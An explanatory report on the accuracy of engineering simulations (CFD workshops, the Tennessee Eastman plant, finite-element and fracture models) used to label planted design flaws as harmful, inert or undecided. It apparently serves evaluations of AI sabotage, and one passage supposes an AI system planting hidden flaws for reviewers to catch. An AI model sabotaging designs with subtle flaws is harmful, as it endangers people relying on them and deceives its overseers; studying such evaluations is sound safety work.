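The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA) runs workshops in which many groups simulate the same aircraft and compare their results with each other and usually with wind-tunnel measurements. The drag workshops study flight at or near cruise. At the first drag workshop, about 20% of the 38 solutions were statistical outliers, and the scatter in predicted drag was more than ten times what aircraft designers wanted.

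Agreement is now better in ordinary flight. AIAA's *AVIATION 2024 Touch Base* (2024) describes the seventh workshop's results as consistent up to a lift coefficient of about 0.61, where the aircraft's nose begins to pitch up. (The lift coefficient is the lift divided by the wing area and by ρV²/2, where ρ is the air density and V is the airspeed.) Beyond that point the solutions spread widely, even though the organisers had shifted the curves to match the measurements near cruise. At the sixth workshop, only five solutions matched the test data beyond the equivalent point, according to AIAA's *CFD Drag Prediction Workshop VII (DPW-7)* (2024). A group formed to find the cause of the scatter was due to take part in the eighth workshop, which AIAA scheduled for June 2026.

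The high-lift workshops study aircraft set up for landing, with slats extended from the front of the wing and flaps from the back. AIAA's *5th High Lift Prediction Workshop* (2024) measures scatter as 2√3 (about 3.5) times the standard deviation of the lift coefficients the groups submitted. The figures below come from its preliminary analysis.

| Aircraft | Flight condition | RANS | Hybrid | Wall-modelled LES |
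|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slats only | Low angle | 0.048 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| Slats and flaps | Low angle | 0.077 | 0.087 | 0.148 |
| Slats, flaps and engine housings | Low angle | 0.097 | 0.255 | 0.167 |
| Slats only | Near maximum lift | 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Slats and flaps | Near maximum lift | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Slats, flaps and engine housings | Near maximum lift | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

A scatter of 0.47 is almost a fifth of a maximum lift coefficient of around 2.5, which is typical for an airliner about to land. Methods that need more computation than RANS scatter much less near maximum lift, but they scatter more than RANS at low angles of attack with the flaps extended. AIAA also found no sign that scatter near maximum lift was shrinking from one workshop to the next.

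Some of the scatter comes from how people use the software. For a plain wing and body at a moderate angle, AIAA compared RANS groups that used the same turbulence model, a suitable mesh and enough iterations. Their lift coefficients all fell between 1.076 and 1.080. Across all RANS results, the range was 1.065 to 1.085, and the wall-modelled LES results spanned about 0.1. Two wind tunnels would probably agree to within 0.01. Nobody had measurements for this case, so the agreement shows only that the careful groups solved the same equations correctly, and their results could still differ from the real lift.

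A simulation can also predict lift correctly for the wrong reasons. *High-Lift Prediction Workshops* (Rumsey, 2024) reviews the first four workshops and concludes that this was typically the case when RANS gave reasonable lift near stall. RANS usually predicted too much separation on the outer wing and, beyond stall, too little near the body. Someone who checked only the clean twin's total lift might accept such a simulation and then use it to judge a flaw on the outer wing, where the simulated flow was already wrong.

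Two of Rumsey's other findings affect how an evaluator should set up a pair of runs. At the second workshop, most simulations that left out the small brackets holding the slats predicted that lift would keep rising well past the angle at which the real wing stalled. Simplifying a shape can remove the feature that causes failure, as it can when structural analysts delete fillets. Near stall, a simulation can converge to either of two solutions, one with far more separation than the other, depending on the flow it starts from. If the clean twin reached the high-lift solution and the flawed design the low-lift one, a harmless change would appear to cause a stall. Both runs should therefore start in the same way, and the analyst should rerun any surprising case from a different starting flow.

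### How small a flaw can a flow simulation resolve?

Scatter between groups partly overstates the difficulty, because both twins run with the same settings and some of the error cancels when the evaluator subtracts one result from the other.

The workshops give mixed evidence about how much of the error cancels when simulations are compared. At the fifth, the groups' lift values varied too widely to support a useful conclusion about lift at large scale, but the groups mostly agreed with each other and with early measurements on how lift changed as the scale increased. At the third, the simulations predicted the effect of adding engine housings fairly well, except near maximum lift. The closest test to a planted flaw was at the first, where groups simulated a flap set at 20° instead of 25°. As a whole, they greatly overestimated its effect at a high angle of attack near maximum lift. At the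 fourth, RANS failed to predict the effect of flap angle even at a low angle of attack. Rumsey attributes such failures to separation, so the errors are least likely to cancel when the flaw changes where the flow separates.

We can make this more precise. If the errors in the two runs have the same standard deviation σ and a correlation r, the error in the difference has a standard deviation of

σ√(2(1 − r)).

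The next table applies this to the aircraft with slats, flaps and engine housings, taking σ from the workshop's scatter and requiring the flaw's effect to be at least two standard deviations. Nobody seems to have measured r for planted flaws, so the table's two values, r = 0 (no error cancels) and r = 0.9 (most of it cancels), are only illustrations.

| Method and condition | σ | Smallest change in lift coefficient if r = 0 | If r = 0.9 |
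|---|---|---|---|
| RANS, low angle | 0.028 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| RANS, near maximum lift | 0.136 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Wall-modelled LES, near maximum lift | 0.055 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

Given these figures, any of the methods would clearly detect a flaw that lowered a maximum lift coefficient of 2.5 by 20%. A 3% reduction, or 0.075, would be too small for RANS to detect near stall, and wall-modelled LES would detect it only if most of the error cancelled. The figures may also understate the error, because errors that every group shares don't appear in the scatter.

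Even if a simulation accurately predicts the difference between the original and flawed designs, the label can still be wrong, because the failure criterion is usually an absolute value. Suppose the aircraft needs a maximum lift coefficient of at least 2.45. A simulation gives 2.60 for the original design and 2.50 for the flawed one, so both pass. But if a wind tunnel has measured 2.50 for the original, the evaluator can subtract the simulated difference of 0.10 from that measurement. That gives 2.40 for the flawed design, which fails, so the flaw is harmful. This correction works only if someone has tested the original design, which is one reason to plant flaws in well-studied designs.

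Simulations of cars give a similar result, even with no stall involved. *DrivAerRim* (2026), a collection of 904 simulations of a car with different wheel rims, compared four RANS models with wind-tunnel measurements of the change in drag from closing the rims. All four predicted the right direction of change, but only two came close to its measured size, and the other two gave more than twice that. If a flaw actually adds 0.005 to a car's drag coefficient and the specification allows an increase of 0.008, a model that doubled the effect would give 0.010, and an engineer relying on it would wrongly conclude that the flaw is harmful.

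NASA has been trying to get wall-modelled LES to predict maximum lift to within 5%. *The State of Scale-Resolving Simulations for Aircraft High-Lift Applications* (Coleman, Malik and colleagues, 2025) summarises a discussion at a NASA workshop in May 2025. Participants agreed that the method had improved substantially, but nobody had yet demonstrated it on a realistic high-lift shape that researchers had not already used to check their simulations. They also noted that it still requires expertise, particularly in meshing, and often does worse than RANS at low angles of attack. A design with a planted flaw is a new shape, so success on familiar aircraft is limited evidence that the method will work on it.

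### Balancing a whole plant

A process simulator gives up this detail to cover more equipment. It treats a reactor or a separator as a box and keeps accounts for it. For each substance,

rate of accumulation = flow in − flow out + amount that reactions produce − amount that they use up.

A similar equation covers energy, with terms for heating, cooling and the heat that reactions release. A steady-state simulation sets every accumulation term to zero and solves for flows, temperatures and compositions that can stay constant over time.

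The Tennessee Eastman process is a public example. James Downs and Ernest Vogel of the Eastman Chemical Company published it in 1993, basing it on a real plant but altering the details. Researchers have used it ever since to test control systems and fault detectors. As *SensorSCAN* (2022) describes it, the plant turns four gases, labelled A, C, D and E, into two liquid products, G and H. It has a reactor, a condenser, a separator that divides vapour from liquid, a compressor that sends unused gas back to the reactor, and a stripper that cleans the product.

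Another gas, B, takes no part in the reactions. It makes up 0.5% of a feed of 417.5 kilomoles an hour (kmol/h), or about 2.09 kmol/h, where a kilomole is a fixed number of molecules. Almost all of it has to leave through the purge, a stream of waste gas that flows at 15.1 kmol/h, so at steady state the purge must be about 13.8% B (2.09/15.1). If the feed contained twice as much B, the operators would have to double the purge flow to keep the same composition, and would lose more useful gas. If a designer forgot the purge, the plant would never reach a steady state, because B would keep building up.

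### The property package

Besides these balances, the simulator needs a *property package*, a set of formulas and measured constants that predicts how much of a mixture boils at a given temperature and pressure, and what the vapour contains. The user chooses the package from a long list, and a wrong choice can reverse the conclusion about whether a flaw causes failure.

The textbook case is ethanol and water. The simplest package treats them as an ideal mixture, in which molecules of the two substances interact with each other just as they do with their own kind. It predicts that a tall enough distillation column can produce ethanol of any purity. In reality, at atmospheric pressure, a mixture that is about 95.6% ethanol by weight gives off vapour of the same composition, so ordinary distillation can't purify it further. Suppose the specification calls for 99% ethanol, the clean twin has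 a drying unit after its column, and the planted flaw is the removal of that unit. In a simulation with the ideal package, a tall enough column still meets the specification and the flaw appears inert, but with a package fitted to measurements of ethanol and water, the flawed design fails.

Even a small disagreement between packages can matter when two substances boil at similar temperatures. The key quantity is the relative volatility, α, which measures how much more readily one evaporates than the other. If a column has to deliver both substances at 99% purity, the smallest possible number of ideal stages is

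N = ln(99 × 99)/ln α.

This gives 96 stages if α is 1.10 and 81 if it is 1.12. Suppose a planted flaw shortens a column from 150 stages to 90. If α is 1.10, the shortened column can never reach the required purity. If α is 1.12, less than 2% higher, it can, but it would have to boil and condense the mixture many times over and might still exceed a limit on energy use. Before labelling such a flaw, the evaluator should compare the package's predictions with measurements for those two substances near the column's operating conditions.

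### A plant that balances but cannot recover

A steady-state solution shows that the plant could run at certain conditions if nothing disturbed it. A dynamic simulation keeps the accumulation terms and follows the plant, its valves and its controllers over time, so it can show what happens when a feed stops or the cooling water warms up.

The separator in the Tennessee Eastman process shows how a steady-state simulation can miss a flaw. The separator normally holds about 4.9 cubic metres of liquid and discharges 25.2 cubic metres an hour, and the plant shuts down if the liquid falls below 1 cubic metre. If liquid stopped arriving and the outflow continued, the separator would reach that limit in about nine minutes. Suppose a planted flaw halves the size of the vessel, so that it normally holds half as much. Every flow, temperature and composition at steady state stays the same, so a steady-state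 simulation would label the flaw inert. But the vessel would now reach the limit in about three and a half minutes. Unless the controller reduced the outflow in time, a five-minute interruption would shut down the flawed plant but not the unflawed one.

Downs and Vogel gave the plant eight explicit shutdown limits, which makes it unusually convenient as an oracle.

| Quantity | Normal value | Shuts down below | Shuts down above |
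|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor pressure | 2,705 kPa | – | 3,000 kPa |
| Reactor temperature | 120.4°C | – | 175°C |
| Liquid in reactor | 16.6 m³ | 2 m³ | 24 m³ |
| Liquid in separator | 4.9 m³ | 1 m³ | 12 m³ |
| Liquid in stripper | 4.4 m³ | 1 m³ | 8 m³ |

Pressure has one of the tightest margins, at 295 kPa, or 11% of its normal value.

The plant also needs a controller before anyone can use these limits. Its reactions release heat, and *SensorSCAN* notes that it is unstable without control. Without a controller, the clean twin would drift to a shutdown by itself, and the but-for test would leave every flaw undecided. The controller is therefore part of the design, and two evaluators who choose different controllers may label the same flaw differently.

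### Twenty preset faults

The simulation comes with 20 faults that the user can switch on. Some researchers count 21 because they add a valve stuck in one position. According to *SensorSCAN*, faults 1 to 7 are sudden changes in a process variable, faults 8 to 12 make a variable fluctuate more, fault 13 is a slow drift in the reactions, and faults 14 and 15 are sticking valves. The causes of faults 16 to 20 are not given.

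Most of these faults are outside disturbances, such as warmer cooling water, rather than design mistakes, so they are more useful to a sabotage evaluation as load cases. The evaluator would plant a flaw in the equipment or the controller, run the flawed and unflawed versions through each fault, and count a shutdown as failure. Some faults add random variation, so both runs need the same random numbers.

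This makes it important to know which faults shut down the clean twin. The fault lists in detection studies, such as *Deep Compression of Neural Networks for Fault Detection* (2021), give the variable that changes and the type of change, but not whether the plant shuts down. *Fault Detection and Identification using Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) comes closer, describing three groups of faults. *Controllable* faults hardly affect the process because the control system compensates well for them. After a *back-to-control* fault, the measurements return to normal but some valves or inputs stay at unusual settings. *Uncontrollable* faults need an operator to step in. Without an operator, an uncontrollable fault could reach a shutdown limit, but the grouping does not establish that it would.

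Fault 6, the loss of one of the feeds of A, is a strong candidate. Each molecule of either product uses one molecule of A and one of C. The plant's largest feed supplies about 202 kmol/h of A and 213 of C, and the lost feed had supplied the rest of the A needed. Without it, more than 10 kmol/h of C has nothing to react with. The purge normally removes about 3.6 kmol/h of C, so gas accumulates and the pressure rises unless the controller opens the purge much further or cuts the other feeds. Either response might keep the plant running at lower production, but without one the reactor could reach 3,000 kPa.

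### How control can make a fault inert

Fault 4 raises the inlet temperature of the reactor's cooling water from 35°C to 40°C. The water normally leaves at 94.6°C, so it warms by 59.6°C as it cools the reactor. After the fault, it can warm by only 54.6°C before reaching the same outlet temperature. To remove the same heat, the controller has to increase the flow by about 9% (59.6/54.6), which means opening the valve from 41% to 45%. The reactor returns to its normal temperature, and the fault is inert by the shutdown criterion.

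A planted flaw can reduce the cooling margin without affecting normal operation. Suppose the flaw is a cooling valve that, when fully open, passes only 43% as much water as the original valve would. In normal operation the reactor needs 41%, so the flaw has no effect on its temperature. With fault 4 it needs 45%, but the controller can't open the valve any further, so the reactor warms up. A dynamic simulation then has to determine whether the reactor reaches a limit before something else stops the rise. An evaluator who simulated only normal conditions would label the flaw inert without having tested it when the reactor needs more cooling than the valve can supply.

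As with the bracket, whether a fault causes failure depends on the criterion. Fault 2 doubles the amount of B in the largest feed. A controller that doubles the purge can keep the plant well inside its shutdown limits, so the fault can be harmless by that criterion. But purging loses feed, and lost feed is the largest part of the plant's operating cost, so the same fault would be harmful if the specification capped that cost. *Fault Detection and Identification using Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* argues that a good detector should raise an alarm for back-to-control faults even though the measurements recover, because the plant has left its normal state.

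Faults 3, 9 and 15 are well known for having little visible effect on the data. Fault 3 is a sudden change in the temperature of the D feed, fault 9 is random variation in that temperature, and fault 15 is a sticking valve in the condenser's cooling water. *Deep Compression of Neural Networks for Fault Detection* follows common practice in leaving all three out of its test, on the grounds that they cause no observable change in the average or the variability of the data.

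Fault 3 is faint because it warms the D feed by 5°C, and D makes up only about 6% of the gas entering the reactor. If the gases have similar heat capacities per mole, the mixture warms by about 0.3°C, which the reactor's cooling can easily absorb. The effect is still not zero. *Hierarchical Deep Recurrent Neural Network based Method for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2020) notes that the three faults produce similar but not identical responses, and that they could be told apart with a perfect model and no noise. An evaluator has a perfect model, because the simulation is the plant in this test, and can also switch off the noise. The evaluator can then subtract a run without the fault from a run with it to measure exactly how far each fault moves the plant towards a limit. A reviewer who sees only noisy measurements cannot do this.

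A flaw that is hard to detect can still be harmful, but in this plant it is likely to be harmless, because the measurements include the pressure, the temperature and the three liquid levels that trigger a shutdown. If none of these moves noticeably, none crosses its limit. Fault 3 therefore would not stop the plant, and missing it should not count against a detector, just as missing an equivalent mutant should not count against a test suite.

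This argument is weaker for the sticking valve in fault 15, because a sticking valve does little damage while it doesn't need to move. *Exercise 14*, a university exercise on controlling the plant, adds four deliberate changes to the preset faults: a 15% cut in production, a shift in the product mix from equal parts G and H to 40% G and 60% H, a 60 kPa drop in reactor pressure, and a 2% increase in the B content of the purge. Some of these changes would require the condenser's cooling to adjust, as would fault 5, which warms its cooling water. The sticking valve should be labeled "inert" only if runs that combine it with such changes support that label, since fault 15 alone barely tests the valve.

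## When is the simulator's error large enough to change the verdict?

In tests on the Tennessee Eastman process, the simulation is the plant, so a simulated shutdown is a real one by definition. For a real bracket or platform, the simulated margin differs from the true one, and the label is wrong if the error changes the margin's sign. An error of 20 MPa would not change the label of the 10 mm bracket, whose margin against yield is 100 MPa, but it could reverse the label of the 8 mm bracket, whose margin is about 16 MPa.

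A simulator's error has three sources. *Discretisation error* comes from replacing continuous space and time with a finite mesh and time steps. *Input error* comes from wrong values for the loads, dimensions or material properties. *Model-form error* comes from equations that leave out or misstate some of the physics, so it remains even when the inputs are exact and the program solves its equations perfectly. Engineers use *verification* to check that a program solves its equations correctly, and *validation* to compare its predictions with measurements of the real thing. Verification can't reveal model-form error, because a program that solves the wrong equations correctly would still pass.

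*FEM-Bench* (Mohammadzadeh, Shor and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual verification checks for finite-element programs. In a patch test, a small group of elements must reproduce a uniform stress exactly. In an equilibrium check, the forces at the supports must balance the loads. Other checks test for symmetry and for results that converge as the mesh gets finer. A program can fail all of these checks and still run without an error message.

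### Refining the mesh

The way a result changes with the mesh shows roughly how much discretisation error is left. Once the elements are small enough, many results follow

f(h) ≈ f₀ + C hᵖ,

where h is the element size, f(h) the computed result, f₀ the result an infinitely fine mesh would give, C a constant and p the order of convergence. Three meshes are enough to find all three unknowns. Suppose the peak stress in the 8 mm bracket is 210 MPa with 4 mm elements, 228 MPa with 2 mm elements and 232.5 MPa with 1 mm elements. The stress rose by 18 MPa and then by 4.5 MPa, a quarter as much. Since 4 = 2², p is 2. If every further halving also cuts the increase to a quarter, the remaining increases add up to 4.5/(2² − 1) = 1.5 MPa, and f₀ is 234 MPa.

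This method is called Richardson extrapolation. Analysts often multiply the remaining error by 1.25 for safety, which here gives a numerical uncertainty of about 1.9 MPa. If the failure criterion were 220 MPa, the bracket would pass on the coarsest mesh and fail on the other two.

Richardson extrapolation works only if the changes shrink steadily. At the perfectly sharp corner discussed earlier, each halving of the element size raised the stress by more than the previous one, so the stress doesn't converge to any f₀. Refinement also can't expose a wrong load or a deleted fillet, because every mesh contains the same mistake.

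An analyst can also estimate the error from a single run, as Scientific American's *How the Math of Cracks Can Make Planes, Bridges and Dams Safer* explains. The computed solution does not satisfy the governing equations exactly, so substituting it into them leaves a remainder. Its stresses also jump at the boundaries between elements, whereas the exact stresses vary smoothly. Large remainders and jumps show where the mesh is too coarse.

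These checks could have prevented the loss of the Sleipner A oil platform, whose concrete base sank in a Norwegian fjord in August 1991 after an internal wall gave way. According to Scientific American, the simulation had predicted only about half the stress on the wall, so the designers gave it too little reinforcement. The loss came to more than $1.6 billion in today's money. The analysis is usually said to have underestimated the shear by 47%. With an error that large, a wall needed a calculated safety factor of about 1.9 (1/0.53) just to hold. Investigators blamed both the simulation's mesh and the way the reinforcement was anchored. But a finer analysis after the accident reportedly put the failure at a depth of 62 m, close to the actual depth of about 65 m, so the equations were adequate and the original analysis had solved them inaccurately.

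### Comparing the simulation with a measurement

An analyst can estimate the effect of input error by varying the inputs and seeing how much the result changes. The bracket's stress is proportional to 1/t², so a 2% error in thickness changes the stress by about 4%. Model-form error is harder to find because it shows up only when someone compares the simulation with a measurement, and the difference between the two also includes every other kind of error.

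The engineering society ASME sets out a way to separate them in its standard V&V 20. The comparison error is

E = simulated value − measured value,

and the validation uncertainty is

u_val = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²),

where the three terms are the standard uncertainties from the numerical solution, the inputs and the measurement. The model-form error then probably lies between E − u_val and E + u_val.

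Suppose a simulation of the 10 mm bracket gives a stress of 150 MPa and strain gauges on a real one give 158 MPa. If the uncertainties are 1.5 MPa for the numerical solution, 6 MPa for the inputs and 4 MPa for the measurement, u_val is 7.4 MPa. E is −8 MPa, so the model probably underestimates the stress by 0.6 to 15.4 MPa. Refining the mesh would hardly narrow this range, because almost all of u_val comes from the inputs and the gauges.

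A small E is reassuring only if u_val is also small. If the gauges were uncertain by 40 MPa, the same simulation would agree with the measurement well within that uncertainty, but the engineer would learn very little about the model.

### Correcting for what the model leaves out

If a model is consistently wrong, it is tempting to measure the error and subtract it. Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan gave this idea its standard statistical form in 2001:

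measurement = ρ × simulation(x, θ) + δ(x) + noise.

Here x describes the design and its operating conditions, θ stands for unknown properties such as a friction coefficient, and ρ is a scaling factor, which many later users set to 1. The *discrepancy term* δ(x) is the part of reality the simulation misses. Statisticians usually assume it varies smoothly with x and estimate it from measurements at several values of x.

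A correction for simulator error is reliable only for designs like those it was measured on, and a planted flaw can make a design too different. Suppose engineers test brackets 9, 10 and 12 mm thick, and the measured stress is always 5% higher than beam theory predicts because the theory ignores the small rounded corner where the plate meets the wall. Adding 5% for an 11 mm bracket with the same corner is reasonable. But if a planted flaw makes the corner sharper, the correction needed might be 100%, and the engineers could not tell that from the tests.

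A second difficulty is that measurements often can't separate θ from δ. *Bayesian inversion for unified ductile phase-field fracture* (2021) studies a standard test specimen. Some fracture models overestimate the specimen's load after yielding unless their material properties are carefully calibrated. Calibration improves the match, but the adjusted properties may be closer to the truth, or they may be wrong in a way that compensates for missing physics. In the second case, the calibrated model may do worse on a different design.

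### A rule with three labels

If an evaluator can put a standard error on each side of the margin, the verdict becomes a probability. For independent, normally distributed errors, the margin g = R − S has a standard error of

σ_g = √(σ_R² + σ_S²),

and the chance of failure is Φ(−g/σ_g), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

Suppose the standard errors are 10% for the bracket's stress and 5% for its yield strength. The 10% might combine 1% from the mesh, 4% from the inputs and 9% from model form. For the 8 mm bracket, the standard errors are 23.4 MPa for stress (σ_S) and 12.5 MPa for yield strength (σ_R), which combine to 26.6 MPa for the margin (σ_g). The margin of 15.6 MPa is 0.59 standard errors, and the chance of yielding is about 28%.

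An evaluator now has to decide how much risk of a wrong label to accept. With a limit of 5%, the rule is:

- *Harmful*: in at least one load case, the flawed design has at least a 95% chance of failing, and the clean twin has at most a 5% chance.
- *Inert*: both designs have at most a 5% chance of failing in every load case, and the model represents every effect that the flaw is likely to have.
- *Undecided*: anything else.

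| Thickness | Stress | Chance of yielding | Label as a flaw in the 10 mm bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 150 MPa | About 1 in 7 million | (Clean twin) |
| 9 mm | 185 MPa | 0.2% | Inert |
| 8 mm | 234 MPa | 28% | Undecided |
| 7 mm | 306 MPa | 95.5% | Harmful |
| 6 mm | 417 MPa | 99.99% | Harmful |

Without an allowance for error, the label changes at 7.75 mm. Under this rule, everything between about 7.0 and 8.5 mm is undecided. The chance of 1 in 7 million for the clean twin shouldn't be taken literally, because it depends on the extreme tail of the normal distribution and is certainly lower than the chance that someone entered the wrong load.

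The 5% limit applies to each load case separately. If an evaluator wants at most a 5% chance that an "inert" design fails in any of 12 load cases, a limit of 0.4% per case is enough, regardless of how the errors in different cases are related.

Discarding the undecided flaws is easy but removes many of the subtle ones, which reviewers are most likely to miss. Reducing the error is better, provided the evaluator reduces whichever part keeps the verdict uncertain. If a more accurate analysis cut the stress error for the 8 mm bracket from 10% to 2%, the chance of yielding would still be 12%, because the yield strength would then be the main source of uncertainty. If the evaluator also measured the steel's yield strength to within 1%, the chance would fall to 0.2%, and the flaw would be inert.

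### Errors that the clean twin cancels

A measurement of the original design can correct for error that both twins share, as with the wing tested in a wind tunnel. For the bracket, the correction uses the ratio of the two stresses, which is still right if the simulation overestimates both loads by the same percentage.

Suppose a strain-gauge test gives 140 MPa for the 10 mm bracket, with a standard error of 3%. The simulation predicts 1.56 times as much stress in the 8 mm bracket, and the evaluator trusts that ratio to within 2%. The estimated stress in the 8 mm bracket is then 219 MPa, with a standard error of 3.6%. If the yield strength is known to within 2%, the chance of yielding is about 0.04%. The verdict on the flaw changes from undecided to inert, although the simulator is no more accurate than before.

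Discretisation error does not always cancel between the twins, even when both have the same element size. Scientific American describes *locking*, a loss of accuracy in some elements when a plate is very thin. A flaw that thins a plate can therefore make the error larger in the flawed design than in the clean twin.

The simulation's error does not cancel between the two designs when the flaw acts through physics that the model lacks. Suppose a planted flaw replaces the bracket's steel with one that has the same stiffness and yield strength but becomes brittle below freezing. A static analysis with a yield criterion gives a stress of 150 MPa against a yield strength of 250 MPa for both designs, so both pass. A finer mesh or more precise inputs would not change this result. The calculated chance of failure is also equally tiny for both, so an engineer relying on the simulation would conclude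 with great confidence that the flaw is inert. This analysis also omits corrosion between two metals, fatigue, and creep (slow stretching under a steady load at high temperature).

A simulator labels every flaw of this kind "inert" unless the flaw also does damage in a way the model covers. Evaluators who use simulation to choose harmful flaws will therefore leave these flaws out of the test. Suppose 60 of 100 planted flaws are harmful, 45 because they raise stress and 15 because they make the material brittle or prone to corrosion. The simulator identifies only the 45 as harmful. If reviewers catch 80% of those but only 20% of the other 15, the measured detection rate is 80%, while the true rate for harmful flaws is 65% (39 of 60). If an AI system plants the flaws, it gets no credit for the other 15.

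This is why the rule for "inert" includes a condition about the model's physics. Before running the simulation, the evaluator should list the ways each flaw could cause failure and check that the model covers them. If the model leaves out any of them, the flaw is undecided, whatever its simulated margin. The list will still miss effects that nobody thought of.

### Predicting how metal tears

Applying the rule requires knowing the size of the error, which engineers often underestimate. The best evidence comes from the Sandia Fracture Challenges, in which Sandia National Laboratories in the United States asked volunteer teams to predict how an unfamiliar metal part would tear. The teams received material data and drawings, and submitted their predictions before seeing the test results.

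In the first challenge, in 2012, 13 teams studied a stainless-steel plate with a notch and three nearby holes. Every team predicted one of the two crack paths that appeared in the tests. Nearly all predicted the force at the first crack to within the experimental scatter, but few predicted how far the notch would open before it cracked.

The two paths resulted from an accidental flaw. In Sandia's main laboratory, the crack ran through an extra hole in nine of ten specimens. In most of the nine, the notch and that hole were too close together, typically by less than 0.1 mm. The only specimen whose holes were within tolerance cracked along the other path. Its peak load was just 3% higher than the average for the other nine, but its notch opened by 3.5 mm before the first crack, compared with an average of 2.4 mm for the others. The misplaced holes would not matter if the plate only had to carry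 8,000 N, but they would be harmful if it had to open by 3 mm without cracking, although a single specimen within tolerance is weak evidence. No team had varied the hole positions in its blind predictions.

*The second Sandia Fracture Challenge* (Boyce, Kramer and colleagues, 2016) reports how well 14 teams predicted the tearing of a titanium-alloy sheet at two loading speeds. Seven teams predicted every measured force up to the peak to within 10% of the experimental range, and five of those also predicted the crack path at both speeds. Only 17 of 84 force predictions fell inside the experimental range.

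The teams estimated their own error poorly. They gave uncertainty bounds for 69 of the 84 predictions, and Boyce and colleagues calculate that the bounds missed the measured range 77% of the time. That figure seems to count as misses some predictions whose central value was inside that range. Without those, the miss rate is still between 52% and 74%. A similar mistake by the evaluator could change the bracket's labels. If the true standard errors were twice as large as the evaluator assumed, the chance of yielding would be 80% at 7 mm and 7% at 9 mm, and both labels would change to undecided.

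The teams' element sizes ranged from 0.05 to 0.5 mm, and finer meshes did not consistently give better predictions, so discretisation error was not the obvious cause of the inaccuracy. Several teams modelled the sheet as more than 10% too stiff, mostly because they did not let it rotate freely on its loading pins. Others used the von Mises criterion, although this alloy yielded in shear at only 0.88 times the stress that von Mises predicts. It behaved more like a Tresca material, and the choice between those two criteria changed the label of the twisted shaft. *Sandia Fracture Challenge 2* (Karlson, Foulk and colleagues, 2016) concludes that a good prediction for this alloy also has to include the heat that tearing generates and the metal's different strengths in different directions.

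The third challenge, in 2017, used a 3D-printed stainless-steel bar with internal channels and a cavity. All 21 teams predicted the correct crack path, according to Kramer, Boyce and colleagues (2019), in *The third Sandia fracture challenge*. The table is based on the teams' original predictions of the load as the bar stretched. (One team gave no values for the last two rows.)

| Stretch | Measured load | Lowest and highest predictions | Predictions within 10% |
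|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 mm | 7.9 kN | 7.5 and 9.4 kN | 19 of 21 |
| 0.50 mm | 8.2 kN | 4.8 and 9.9 kN | 17 of 21 |
| 0.75 mm | 8.2 kN | 0.6 and 9.4 kN | 11 of 20 |
| 1.00 mm | 6.5 kN | 0.03 and 9.0 kN | 1 of 20 |

The value of these simulations as oracles depends on the failure criterion. If the bar had to carry 7 kN at 0.50 mm, 19 of 21 teams would correctly pass it. If it had to carry 5 kN at 1.00 mm, the real bar would still pass, but ten teams would pass it and ten would fail it. A criterion based on local strain would also be risky, because early in the loading the predicted strains at individual points differed from the measured ones by orders of magnitude.

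Printing also leaves small voids in the metal, but these mattered less than expected. In a later study of the same part, *Evolution of damage and failure in an additively manufactured 316L SS structure*, Kramer, Ivanoff and colleagues attribute the small variation between specimens to the large holes and channels, which concentrated stress so strongly that they largely determined how the part behaved. A planted void could therefore be harmless in a part like this but harmful in a plain bar, like the nylon specimens that broke at their voids.

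Predictions of slow crack growth can also be wrong. In a 2022 exercise described by Scientific American, an aerospace company gave the same crack problem to four contractors. Three predicted that the crack would grow much more slowly than it did. An evaluator who relied on those predictions could label a harmful crack inert.

### Nine tests for fracture models

Simulations may do better when the physics is simpler. In the Damage Mechanics Challenge, teams predicted how a printed, rock-like material would break. The organisers chose a material that behaves almost identically from one specimen to the next (Morris, 2024). *Damage Mechanics Challenge* (2024) describes one team's blind predictions, made with a model based on the energy needed to extend a crack. The team sees the results as a sign that such models can capture complex cracking, but acknowledges that a harder test might have exposed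 the models' limits, since real rocks are typically porous and uneven.

Even a clear success on one problem would not show that a fracture model will work on a different flaw. In *Nine circles of elastic brittle fracture*, Kamarei, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue that most fracture models describe one aspect of the problem and can be badly wrong about the rest. They propose nine challenge problems that a laboratory can reproduce with standard equipment. A model that gets any of them wrong is not a viable general predictor of fracture. Three test the strength of the material under uniform stress, using a stretched rod, a plate stretched in two directions and a twisted tube. Four test whether a crack starts from a large existing crack or in a region of uneven stress. The last two test how a crack spreads when its faces open or tear.

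Their values for window glass show why one good result is not enough. The glass has a tensile strength of 40 MPa, a stiffness of 70,000 MPa and a fracture energy of 10 joules per square metre. The last two give a fracture toughness of about 0.84 MPa√m. By the edge-crack formula given earlier, a scratch 1 mm deep lowers the breaking stress to about 13 MPa. For a scratch 0.01 mm deep, the formula gives 133 MPa, but the glass breaks at 40 MPa even without a scratch. Strength, rather than toughness, sets the limit for scratches shallower than about 0.1 mm. An evaluator who validated a toughness-only model on deep scratches and then used it on the 0.01 mm scratch would pass a pane loaded to 60 MPa, although the pane would break.

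Kamarei and colleagues apply the nine problems to two models, one of which a team member helped develop, so tests by independent groups would be useful. The problems cover only brittle, elastic materials under slow loading, so a model could pass all nine and still be unsuitable for the ductile metals in the Sandia challenges.

### What a model needs before anyone relies on it

Two widely used standards describe the evidence a simulation needs before it supports a decision. NASA developed its requirements after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. According to Scientific American's summary, engineers have to show that the underlying physics is valid for the real situation and that the computed solution is acceptably close to the equations' exact solution.

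The resulting standard, NASA-STD-7009, first appeared in 2008. That version scores a simulation from 0 to 4 on eight factors:

- verification
- validation
- the quality of the input data
- the uncertainty of the results
- how sensitive the results are to changes in the inputs
- the model's record in similar uses
- how well the team manages the model
- the qualifications of the people involved.

Engineers have to report the uncertainty of a result along with the result, and warn decision-makers if they used the model outside its tested limits.

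Under ASME's V&V 40, a 2018 standard for medical devices, the user first states the question, describes exactly what the model will do to help answer it, and assesses the risk of relying on the model. This risk depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how bad the consequences of a wrong decision would be. The higher the risk, the stronger the evidence must be on 13 factors, from software quality to the accuracy of the test measurements. The standard sets no universal limit on error, because a 10% error might be harmless for one decision and unacceptable for another.

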